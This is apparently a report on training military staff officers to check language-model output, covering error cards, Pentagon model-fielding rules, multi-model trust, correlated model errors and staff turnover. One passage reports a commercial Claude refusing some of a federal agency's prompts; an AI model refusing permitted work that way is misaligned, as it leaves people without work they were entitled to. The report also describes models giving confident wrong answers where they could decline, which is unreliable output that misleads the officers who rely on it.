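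Knowing how the software works is no substitute for a habit of checking its output. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Participants taught how the system worked understood it better than those taught only what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also found the system more usable, which may have made them less watchful. A lecture on how language models work would stay current longer than a list of faults, but this result gives a school little reason to expect the lecture to improve checking.

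An officer's view of her own ability matters too, because she has to decide whether to trust her judgment over the model's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's views of their own ability. The 249 online participants answered logic questions, saw advice from an AI that was right two times in three, and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated their own scores. About half then received a four-question tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Everyone then answered six more questions.

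| Tutorial group | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who had overrated themselves | Right answers | 46% | 51% |
| | Right answers after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% | 41% |
| 37 people who had underrated themselves | Right answers | 73% | 55% |
| | Right answers after first disagreeing with the AI | 68% | 44% |

The tutorial appeared to help people who overrated themselves and hurt those who underrated themselves. The first group's gain after disagreements narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance, and their overall gain was even less certain. Across all participants, the tutorial had no clear effect.

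He and colleagues suggest that the underraters learned how well they were doing and came to feel superior to the AI. Feeling superior should have made them keep their own answers more often, but their study found the opposite in cases where they had first answered correctly and the AI disagreed. The underraters kept their right answer in 72% of these cases before the tutorial and only 30% afterward.

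Luck probably explains part of the change in both groups. With only six questions, someone who scored higher than she expected may have guessed well on some, and would probably do worse next time with or without a tutorial. The reverse applies to people who scored lower than they expected. A school that gives officers this kind of feedback should therefore compare them with officers who misjudged themselves in the same direction but received no feedback.

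### A stable routine and a short, dated list

The argument for teaching a checking habit supports making it the core of a course, but not leaving out error cues. A better design teaches one checking routine that stays the same through updates, along with a short list of the current version's known faults.

Before opening the summary, the officer could start the routine by writing down what must be true for the plan to work. She then picks out the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, including any condition on her list that the summary omits, and traces each to its source. Her course should have her practise this on several kinds of plan and on outputs from more than one model, so that she doesn't associate the routine with one set of errors. It should also include sound summaries and count it as an error when she rejects one.

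She could use the list to decide where else to look and what to check first when time is short. Each entry should give the model version, the test date, a feature she can see before she checks, and how often the model failed. Two entries might be "annex conditions: 3 wrong of 15" and "load limits: 5 wrong of 10". If all eight errors in the 100-question example were in those two kinds of question, she could catch them all with 25 checks, in about two hours.

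The list should be short, because people in the game did worse with two rules than with one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a written record of errors might help users cope with a somewhat more complicated pattern, so a card beside the screen could list more errors than an officer would reliably remember. The card should omit faults that appear on one try but not the next, unless repeated tests show that they are common.

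If the model changes before anyone has tested the new version, the officer should keep checking the listed items for now, since old cues often retain some value. She should also check more of the unlisted answers where an error would be serious. Once tests show that the model does no worse on a listed item than elsewhere, the unit can remove that item from the list, and she can stop giving it extra checks.

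None of these studies trained separate groups of officers on cues, on a routine and on both, then compared the groups after changing the model. Officers also have more to do under the mixed design than under either method alone, and an officer on a deadline may read the card and skip the routine. Instructors can test for this by planting an error in a high-stakes claim that the card doesn't mention.

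## Model release schedules and military training cycles

The card beside the officer's screen describes one version of the model, so someone has to revise it each time the model changes. Developers decide how often to release new versions, and the military decides how soon its staffs receive them and whether to retrain anyone first.

### The 30-day rule and the time approval takes

In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's digital and AI office to get the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He also made this a main criterion for buying models. He argued that the military is in a race and cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

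The strategy treats slow approval and testing as obstacles. It created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the strategy does not require retraining users when a model changes.

Approval can take far longer than 30 days. Software needs an authority to operate before it can run on a military network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said getting one can take up to two years, so a model may be outdated by the time users get it (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated in Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Companies need clearance too. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for 18 months before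 clearing it for top secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Fielding a newly released model, under the 30-day rule | 30 days |
| ChatGPT, from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil | 203 days |
| Certifying a replacement system | 12 to 18 months |
| Vetting Anthropic for top secret work | 18 months |
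| Authority to operate | Up to 2 years |

These times measure different things. A company needs initial clearance only once, and updating the model in an approved system should be quicker than approving the whole system.

### GenAI.mil's first nine months

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By June, ChatGPT was expected in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August, ChatGPT after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) calls months of security testing.

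The 203-day delay suggests that adding a new supplier takes much longer than 30 days, even when both sides want to move quickly. Google, already on the platform, may be able to update Gemini much faster. The delay does not prove that the Pentagon broke the 30-day rule, because the 203 days are counted from the announcement of a product, not the release of a model. OpenAI may have installed a newer model just before the launch, and the name "ChatGPT Mil" doesn't show which one.

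Slow approval can help training if it leads officials to skip releases. If approval takes a year and officials then start again with the newest release, staffs change models only once a year. If officials instead approve every quarterly release seven months late, staffs still get a new version every three months. Meeting the 30-day rule would make an officer's card go out of date more often than yearly approval would.

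More than 800,000 people had used GenAI.mil a month after its launch, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. DW reported over 1.3 million users after five months, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million in early July, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Roughly a quarter of the July users had therefore started within the previous two months. If Gemini changed in the spring, these newer users learned on a different version from the colleagues who started in December.

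### What the training covers

When the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, it offered all its employees free training "designed to build confidence in using AI". The announcement names the product, Gemini for Government, but not the version. It presents the product's link to Google Search as a way to make outputs reliable, and does not mention teaching people to find the errors that remain. The sessions may cover errors, but confidence is a poor goal for a reliance course because a more confident officer may accept more wrong outputs.

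Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that Hegseth told all personnel to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The launch was so sudden that people in one Army office wondered whether the pop-up advertising it came from a hacker.

The Pentagon's earlier advice was more cautious. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, written by a group that studied generative AI for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), found that the technology's capabilities and limitations were "changing rapidly". It recommended plain-language guidance on both and said users must understand them before using AI where safety or security is at stake.

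An incident in 2025 shows why a training record should name the version of a product as well as the product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and the commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts.

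### How long a yearly qualification stays current

Suppose an officer trains on the day a new version enters service and requalifies every 12 months, while the model changes every three months. The version she trained on is then in service for a quarter of the cycle:

share of the cycle = (months between versions) ÷ (months between qualifications) = 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

The three-month interval is an assumption. Judge Gregory Katsas used the same figure at a hearing in May 2026, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But he was making a legal point and had not measured how much models change.

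The calculation also assumes that the course is ready on release day. If a school needs time to test the new version and revise its lessons, the officer has to train later, and that time is subtracted from the numerator of the fraction. The table shows the effect for an officer who trains as soon as the revised course is ready.

| A new version arrives every | Yearly qualification, course ready at once | Yearly qualification, course ready after one month | Twice-yearly qualification, course ready at once |
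|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 months | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 42% | 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 92% | 100% |

If a school takes three months to revise its course and the model changes every three months, the school will always be teaching a version that has just been replaced. Training officers on a fixed date, regardless of the release schedule, also shortens the time their training stays current. With quarterly releases, they would on average start halfway through a version's life, so even a course that is always up to date would match the model in service for only 12.5% of the year.

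These figures may overstate the problem, because many releases may barely alter the error profile. Suppose each release has a one-in-four chance of changing it enough to matter for the officer's work. Her training would then stay accurate for the first three months, with a 75% chance of lasting through the next three, 56% through the three after that and 42% through the full year. On average, it would be accurate for 68% of the year. If the chance were one in two, the average would be 47%.

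No one has established the right probability for staff work, and the update studies tested only small models on exam and programming questions. An outdated card can still help catch some errors.

### The order to remove Claude

The military sometimes has to replace a model altogether. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon then demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

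That deadline passed on 2 September. Nine days later, the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

In August, the California court ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under one statute. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute, which remains in force (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,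 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, staffs may not get Claude back, because the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, as the California court noted.

Officials and contractors disagreed about how hard the change would be. A source close to Palantir, a defense software company, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, expected a smooth transition and said the department had already deployed OpenAI's models (MeriTalk). Saunders, the contractor, warned of high costs and slow certification.

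Installing a new model does not retrain its users. An officer who had learned where Claude tended to fail would have to start again with a model from another company, because developers have little reason to make their models compatible with a competitor's. Such a change can affect many people, since more than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System, the military's AI-supported command software (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

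This change came with six months' notice, which is enough time to run both models on a unit's test cases and write a new card before the old model is retired. A routine update may come with 30 days' notice or none.

### The case for fielding models quickly

For certified uses, the Pentagon could protect training by freezing the model version that officers trained on. This seems feasible on classified networks because Anthropic could not change a frozen version there. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it runs in a national security system.

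Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court in Washington as holding that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges were explaining why Anthropic's influence over future versions mattered, and did not consider whether a staff might keep one version for a single deployment. Their concern still applies in that case, because a unit that freezes its model gives up every later improvement.

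An invented example, which ignores forgetting, shows how much that can matter. Suppose the first version makes 16 errors in every 100 outputs, and each quarterly release makes 25% fewer errors than the one before. Officers catch 50% of the errors when their training is current and 25% when it is out of date. Those who learned only a checking habit catch 40% on any version. The table shows how many wrong outputs officers accept per 100 outputs.

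| Policy | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the first version | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Update every quarter, train once a year | 8.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Update every quarter, train only in checking | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Update and retrain every quarter | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

Updating without retraining increases accepted errors in the second quarter but reduces them over the year, so Hegseth's rule can help even if nobody revises any courses. The advantage is much larger over two years, the longest approval time that Stanley mentioned. By then the newest version would make fewer than two errors per 100 outputs, so an officer who accepted everything from it would accept fewer errors than a well-trained colleague using the original version.

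The result depends on how fast the models improve. If errors fell by less than about 19% with each release, freezing the model would do better over the first year than updating without retraining. The average also doesn't show which errors users accept. A commander might reasonably refuse a second quarter with more accepted errors if one of them could strand a column at a river.

Freezing a model also gives an enemy time to study it. An enemy who learns which false reports a version accepts can use them until the version changes. Hegseth's strategy calls for pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt, which could shorten the time those reports work, but only if the updates remove the weakness.

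### Deciding when to retrain

Retraining everyone at each release gives the best results in the table, but an hour's lesson for 1.7 million users would take 850 person-years, at 2,000 working hours per person-year, or 3,400 a year with four annual releases. A five-minute note would take about 70 person-years per release. Most of these users do routine work such as personnel paperwork and contracting, where many errors are easy to fix, so the Pentagon could reserve the lesson for people whose mistakes could do serious harm.

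The unit could also retrain officers only when tests show a change that matters. Testers would apply the old card to the results of a regression test and count the errors that an officer following it would accept. In the 100-question example, that number rises from zero to five, which would justify a lesson. If the number fell, a short note on which checks to relax would be enough. If one in four releases crossed the threshold, officers would retrain for updates about once a year on average instead of four times. The tests can miss faults that the unit's cases don't cover, so officers would still need to be in the habit of checking.

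The school could also certify officers on checking alone. Their certificates would stay valid after each update, and the school would have less to revise. In the table, this does better than yearly training on error cues, but only because the example assumes that the habit catches 40% of errors. At 30%, its average would be 7.7, and yearly training would be the better choice. Officers would still need refreshers. If these were held every three months, they would coincide with quarterly releases, so the same sessions could introduce any new error cues.

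For most staff work, it is probably best to update quickly, train everyone in checking, and use test results to decide who needs another lesson. A short freeze makes sense for a unit in the middle of an operation, or for a use where a new kind of error would be disastrous.

The 30-day rule leaves enough time for this if testers get the model on the day of its public release. By the earlier estimate, a clerk could score a test of 200 cases in about ten hours, so a note could be ready before the model reaches the staff. The Pentagon could require such a note before any new version is put to high-stakes use. This would add little delay unless the tests found a serious problem.

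## Several language models in use side by side

A note about a new version is useful only if the officer connects it with the right model. On GenAI.mil she can now ask Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok the same question, and each has its own pattern of errors. She may form a separate opinion of each model, or a single opinion of "the AI" based on her experience with all of them.

### One judgment for each tool or one for all

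Component-specific trust means judging each tool on its own record, while system-wide trust means applying one judgment to all of them. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also starts to doubt the car's other automated systems.

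Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested which strategy people use. Their 36 participants steered a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid that they could follow or ignore. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. When one aid was unreliable, participants also trusted the reliable one less.

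The bad aid made up half of that system, so later experiments added more good ones. The effect persisted with four gauges, which had three perfect aids and one faulty one, and with eight. The eight-gauge experiment also found that false alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than missed faults did. A model that warns of a problem with a sound bridge may therefore reduce trust in the other models more than one that fails to mention a real problem.

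Information about the aids and feedback on results both improved people's overall performance in the four-gauge experiment. But participants still treated the aids as a unit under almost every condition, so a briefing that names the weak tool may not be enough to make people treat it differently from the others.

Rice and colleagues also tested the effect with online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault, and then rated their trust in five devices, including the autopilot and the landing gear. In the other, 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. The failure accounted for 37% of the differences between people's average ratings in the aircraft survey and 33% in the car survey. Those averages include the failed device, so part of the effect is distrust of that device itself.

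People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the working devices. Age, gender, education and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss, so it would be hard for a school to use personnel files to identify the officers most at risk.

### When one AI system's failure counts against others

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) used a survey experiment with several tasks to study whether distrust spreads from one AI system to another. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. The proposed explanation is that a failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which affects their willingness to use any AI tool.

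*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which an AI system's error damaged people's views of other AI systems more than a comparable human error damaged their views of other humans, apparently because people believe AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. A commander who finds that one language model has miscounted the ammunition might doubt every model, but would be unlikely to doubt every clerk after one clerk made the same mistake.

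Some of that doubt is reasonable with language models, because they get many of the same questions wrong. If one model drops a condition from an annex, the officer has some reason to check how another handles annexes, but much less reason to assume that the two make errors equally often. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, a perfect aid stayed perfect however the other aid performed, so trusting it less was a mistake.

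### Credit that a weaker model has not earned

System-wide trust can also make people trust a bad tool too much. Suppose someone averages the records of all her tools and rates each one at that average. With one perfect tool and one that is 75% reliable, she rates both at 87.5%, which is 12.5 points too low for the good tool and 12.5 too high for the bad one. With seven perfect tools and one that is 70% reliable, she rates all eight at about 96%, which is less than 4 points too low for each good tool but about 26 too high for the bad one. Adding good tools therefore makes her underrate each good tool less and overrate the bad one more.

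Real users won't average so neatly, and there is less evidence that unearned trust carries over between AI systems than that distrust does. The closest measurement comes from Biswas and colleagues, who found that users' beliefs carried over between tasks within one system. Carry-over between products from different companies could be weaker.

### What a confident answer is worth

Current models differ enough for unearned credit to be costly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they answer wrongly when they could have admitted to not knowing:

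guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly than Astra, but when Astra did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

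The table shows what those rates would mean for two models if each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. The figure of 60 is invented, and it is the same for both models to keep their knowledge equal.

| | Guess rate of 4% | Guess rate of 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 1.6 | 23.6 |
| Partial answers or none | 38.4 | 16.4 |
| Chance that a full answer is wrong | 3% | 28% |

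Both models may sound equally sure of their answers. If a five-minute check catches every error, the officer should check an answer from the cautious model when an error would waste more than about three hours, and an answer from the guessing model when an error would waste more than 18 minutes. An officer who judges both by their combined record would estimate a 17% chance of error for each and check any answer when an error would waste more than 29 minutes. She would check some of the cautious model's answers unnecessarily and accept some of the guessing model's answers that she should have checked.

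A model that gets more questions right can also be riskier to believe. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, for a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54, with about 59% right and 5% wrong.

These questions test recall, but a staff mostly gives models documents to work from. A model that guesses at obscure facts might still summarise a plan faithfully, so a unit can't use the figures to predict how often each model will omit a condition.

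### Using one model to check another

An officer with several models can ask a second one the same question and accept the answer if both agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. The value of their agreement depends on how often they are wrong together:

share of agreed answers that are wrong ≤ (both wrong) ÷ (both right + both wrong)

| Of 100 questions | Errors are independent | Both wrong on 5 questions |
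|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong, at most | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The percentages are maximums because two wrong answers may differ, which would warn the officer. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge can carry tanks, two wrong answers are always the same, so the maximum applies.

Shared errors also make disagreement between models less useful as a sign of error. If errors are independent, the second model disagrees with the first on at least nine of the first model's ten errors. If both are wrong on five of those questions, the second model may disagree with the first on only the other five.

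*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent. The 5% case above corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. The next table applies Liu's measurements to models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Source of the second answer | Measured correlation | Agreed answers that are wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 0.68 | 7.6% |
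| A model from the same family | 0.52 | 6.2% |
| A model from another family | 0.47 | 5.8% |

A second opinion from another family therefore cuts the error rate in accepted answers by a little under half, compared with almost 90% if the models' errors were independent. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding more models. By Liu's formula, four models with a correlation of 0.47 would all be wrong on about 2.7% of questions, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

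### How often models give the same wrong answer

Even models from different companies can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

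More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the analysis controlled for developer. An army that buys the best models from two companies may find their errors less independent than it expects. Better models make fewer errors in total, though, so using both may still be worthwhile.

Some pairs of models make more independent errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*) studied 38 models on ten tests. They compared patterns in the text of the models' ordinary answers, then measured how much more often than chance each pair gave the same wrong answer. This excess was about half as large for the pairs with the most dissimilar text patterns as for those with the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted shared errors poorly, so an officer who reads two differently argued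 summaries can't conclude that the models fail on different questions.

How often models are right when they agree also depends on the subject. Liu found that when four models all agreed, they were right on 99.5% of a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of graduate science questions and 70.2% of questions on a broad test of knowledge. Majority votes were right on fewer than half of the questions in the last two tests, so the figures for those tests don't describe easier work. Some of the shared science errors arose because every model applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question called for another. Models that all assume a standard vehicle weight could agree on a wrong fuel estimate in the same way.

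Models also make unanimous errors on obscure facts. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%).

A model's consistency also doesn't show that it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 the same science questions repeatedly. When the model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts at a question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small comparison with three Claude models, GPT-4.1 and each Claude model chose the same wrong answer on 50% to 71% of the questions both missed. A few of those questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they were.

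All of this concerns questions with short answers. When two models summarise the same plan, they also share their input, so a missing page or a false report can cause errors in both summaries, however different the models are.

### How to ask for a second opinion

The second model should do the work itself instead of reviewing the first model's answer. In Liu's experiments, each model solved the problem without seeing another's work, and choosing the answer with the most agreement worked better than asking one model to score its own candidate answers. The officer could have the second model list the conditions in the plan and compare its list with the first model's summary. If a condition appears only in the second model's list, she knows which page of the plan to check.

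A model that grades another can also distort a unit's records. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked shared errors as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. A unit that uses its old model to grade a new one could therefore reject a real improvement. The unit needs answers that a person has verified, at least for a sample large enough to correct the judge's scores.

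### Labels, track records and a shared screen

A label with the model's name and version lets an officer trace an error to the tool that made it. A reliability figure on the label helps only if she knows what it measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on its own test. An officer comparing OpenAI's 2% for this model with Artificial Analysis's 11% for another would wrongly conclude that the other model guesses more.

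Even a well-defined performance record applies only to the model version that was tested. Artificial Analysis found that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But on one test in the firm's coding index, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol because it was more likely to omit key facts.

A unit can use its own checks to keep a separate record for each model. It would need about 30 checked answers from each model to have a good chance of distinguishing an error rate of 3% from one of 28%, but about 750 from each to distinguish 3% from 6%. Small differences are not worth trying to detect, and a few weeks of checks should be enough to find large ones. The records should cover each kind of task separately, because a model that does well on summaries may do badly on fuel.

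A common interface saves officers from learning several products, but it also makes every model look the same. That could encourage system-wide trust, although the gauge experiments did not test this. If the software chooses a model for each question without showing which one it used, the officer can't judge the models separately. Giving each model a distinct, humanlike character, an approach Lopez et al. explore for consumer products, might help her tell them apart. But in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a human name and manner seemed to make people worse at choosing when to use an AI. Showing the model's version and its error rate for the task beside each answer looks safer.

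Even that display would change only some of her decisions. Whether the cautious or the guessing model answered should affect her choice only when an error would waste between 18 minutes and about three hours. An error about a river crossing would waste far more than that, so she should open the plan whichever model wrote the summary.

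## Staff turnover and what a unit knows about its tools

The bridge incident could have begun months before the officer arrived. In the spring, a captain in the same headquarters noticed that the model had dropped a condition from the main text of a plan. He corrected the summary, mentioned it to the major at the next desk and went back to work. Both moved to new posts over the summer. The captain still remembers the fault, but nobody still at the headquarters could warn the officer.

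### How a unit forgets when its people do not

Organisational forgetting is the loss over time of experience an organisation could once draw on. It happens when people's skills fade without use, and also when people leave and take their knowledge with them. A refresher would not have helped this headquarters, because the people who stayed had never heard of the fault.

A unit can also lose its transactive memory, a group's knowledge of who knows what. Suppose the captain who found the fault stays, but only the major knows he found it. If the major leaves, a newcomer has no reason to ask the captain about it. If each has a one-in-three chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both remain is 44% after one year and 9% after three.

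### How quickly staffs change

About a third of US service members move to a new station each year, according to *Military Personnel* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. GAO's *Military Compensation* (2015) gives the median time officers spent at one location in the continental United States before moving.

| Service | Years covered | Yearly medians, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 2009–2014 | 32 to 34 |
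| Navy | 2001–2014 | 25 to 33 |
| Marine Corps | 2008–2014 | 24 to 35 |
| Air Force | 2003–2014 | 35 to 43 |

An officer can change jobs without changing location, so time on any one staff may be shorter than time at that location. The law sets a two-year minimum for joint posts, which involve more than one service, but allows waivers (govinfo's *Length of joint duty assignments*). The Navy writes orders to these posts for at least 24 months, according to MyNavyHR's *Joint Tour Lengths*.

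*Air Force Assignment Durations* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that Air Force officers in the continental United States averaged less than three years on station at every grade, although policy requires at least three. Turnover is even faster in the Coast Guard, which moves more than 40% of its active-duty personnel each year (GAO, *Coast Guard*, 2024).

If a third of a staff leaves at random each year, the share of those who saw a given fault and are still there after t years is

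share left = (2/3)^t

After three years, that is 8/27, or about 30%. Real postings are less random. If everyone served exactly three years, none of the witnesses would be left by then.

| Years since the fault appeared | A third leave at random each year | Everyone serves exactly three years | A fifth leave at random each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 51% |

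The last column shows what longer tours might achieve. Atkinson and colleagues estimate that enforcing five-year tours for many Air Force posts in the continental United States would save $240 million a year. The Pentagon has also told the services to cut spending on moves by 10% in fiscal 2027 and 40% in fiscal 2029 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Eyes Fewer PCS Moves for Troops to Cut Costs*).

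A unit can more quickly improve its chances of retaining knowledge of a fault by telling more people. If only the captain knows, there is a 30% chance that he will still be there in three years. If he tells two colleagues, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the three will be.

Turnover can peak just before a deployment. RAND's *Army Reserve Units Have High Turnover Prior to Deployment* (2010) reports that 40% to 50% of soldiers in deploying US units had been in the unit for less than a year, because the services transfer people in to bring units up to strength. Reserve units therefore try to train in the last few months before they mobilise. If they train earlier, they have to repeat some of it. These figures cover whole units rather than their staffs, but a headquarters that briefs its people on a model's faults a year before deployment may have to brief many of their replacements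 too.

### Evidence from shipyards, engineers and ambulances

The best-known evidence of organisational forgetting comes from American shipyards in the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that knowledge acquired through production depreciated rapidly, so a yard's total past output overstated how much of that knowledge it still had.

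Later work weakens that conclusion. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives, accounted for changes in what the yards were building, and estimated much less forgetting, possibly none. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge over seven years at an architectural engineering firm. Engineering is closer to staff work than shipbuilding is, but engineering projects leave drawings and calculations behind, while a corrected summary may leave no record of what was learned.

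*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) followed individual paramedics on ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Tracking individuals made it possible to separate the effect of staff leaving from that of skills fading, which can't be done with company totals. Both caused losses, but the effect of turnover was twice as large.

In the simplest version of their model, where newcomers learn as much from each new call as veterans do, the split depends on two numbers:

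turnover's share of the loss = (λ − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

λ is the share of past experience that still counts after a given period if the person stays, and γ is the share if the person leaves. For example, if λ is 90% and γ is 70%, the company loses 30% of a departing paramedic's experience. It would have lost 10 points of that even if the paramedic had stayed, so turnover accounts for the other 20, or two thirds of the loss. If good records raised γ to 85%, the loss would halve to 15%. These values are invented to match the two-to-one result, but David and Brachet do argue that failing to record experience can make both kinds of loss worse.

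The result may not carry over to a headquarters. Ambulance companies have to send whichever crew is close and free, so they can't easily match a call to the person who knows most about it. A headquarters staff has a better chance of matching a task to the right person, provided somebody knows whom to ask.

### Army units and returning teams

Army research on turnover is mixed. O'Mara (1989), in *Relationship of Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance*, studied 31 platoons from one brigade during two weeks of simulated combat at the National Training Center in California. Observers gave better ratings to platoons whose members had spent longer in their company, and the link was stronger for squad leaders than for their soldiers. Time in the platoon had no significant link with performance, which suggests that moving people within a company does less harm than bringing in outsiders.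 Platoons that had emphasised collective training at home also tended to do better, while those that had emphasised individual training did worse.

The study was exploratory, and good units may simply keep their people longer. RAND's *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (2008), however, looked at battalion leaders, who are closer to the staff officer's level, and found no strong or widespread link between stable leadership and proficiency at the same training center. Neither study measured what units knew about their equipment's faults, and a battalion might lose that knowledge when its leaders change even if it still fights equally well.

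Teams lose skill even when nobody leaves. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students for five hours on a simulated oil rig rescue. The students worked both in teams of three, with one role each, and alone, handling all three roles at once. They returned after an average of 73 days.

| Average score, out of 600 | End of training | First mission after the gap | Third mission after the gap |
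|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 141 | 86 | 162 |
| Working as a team | 279 | 211 | 299 |

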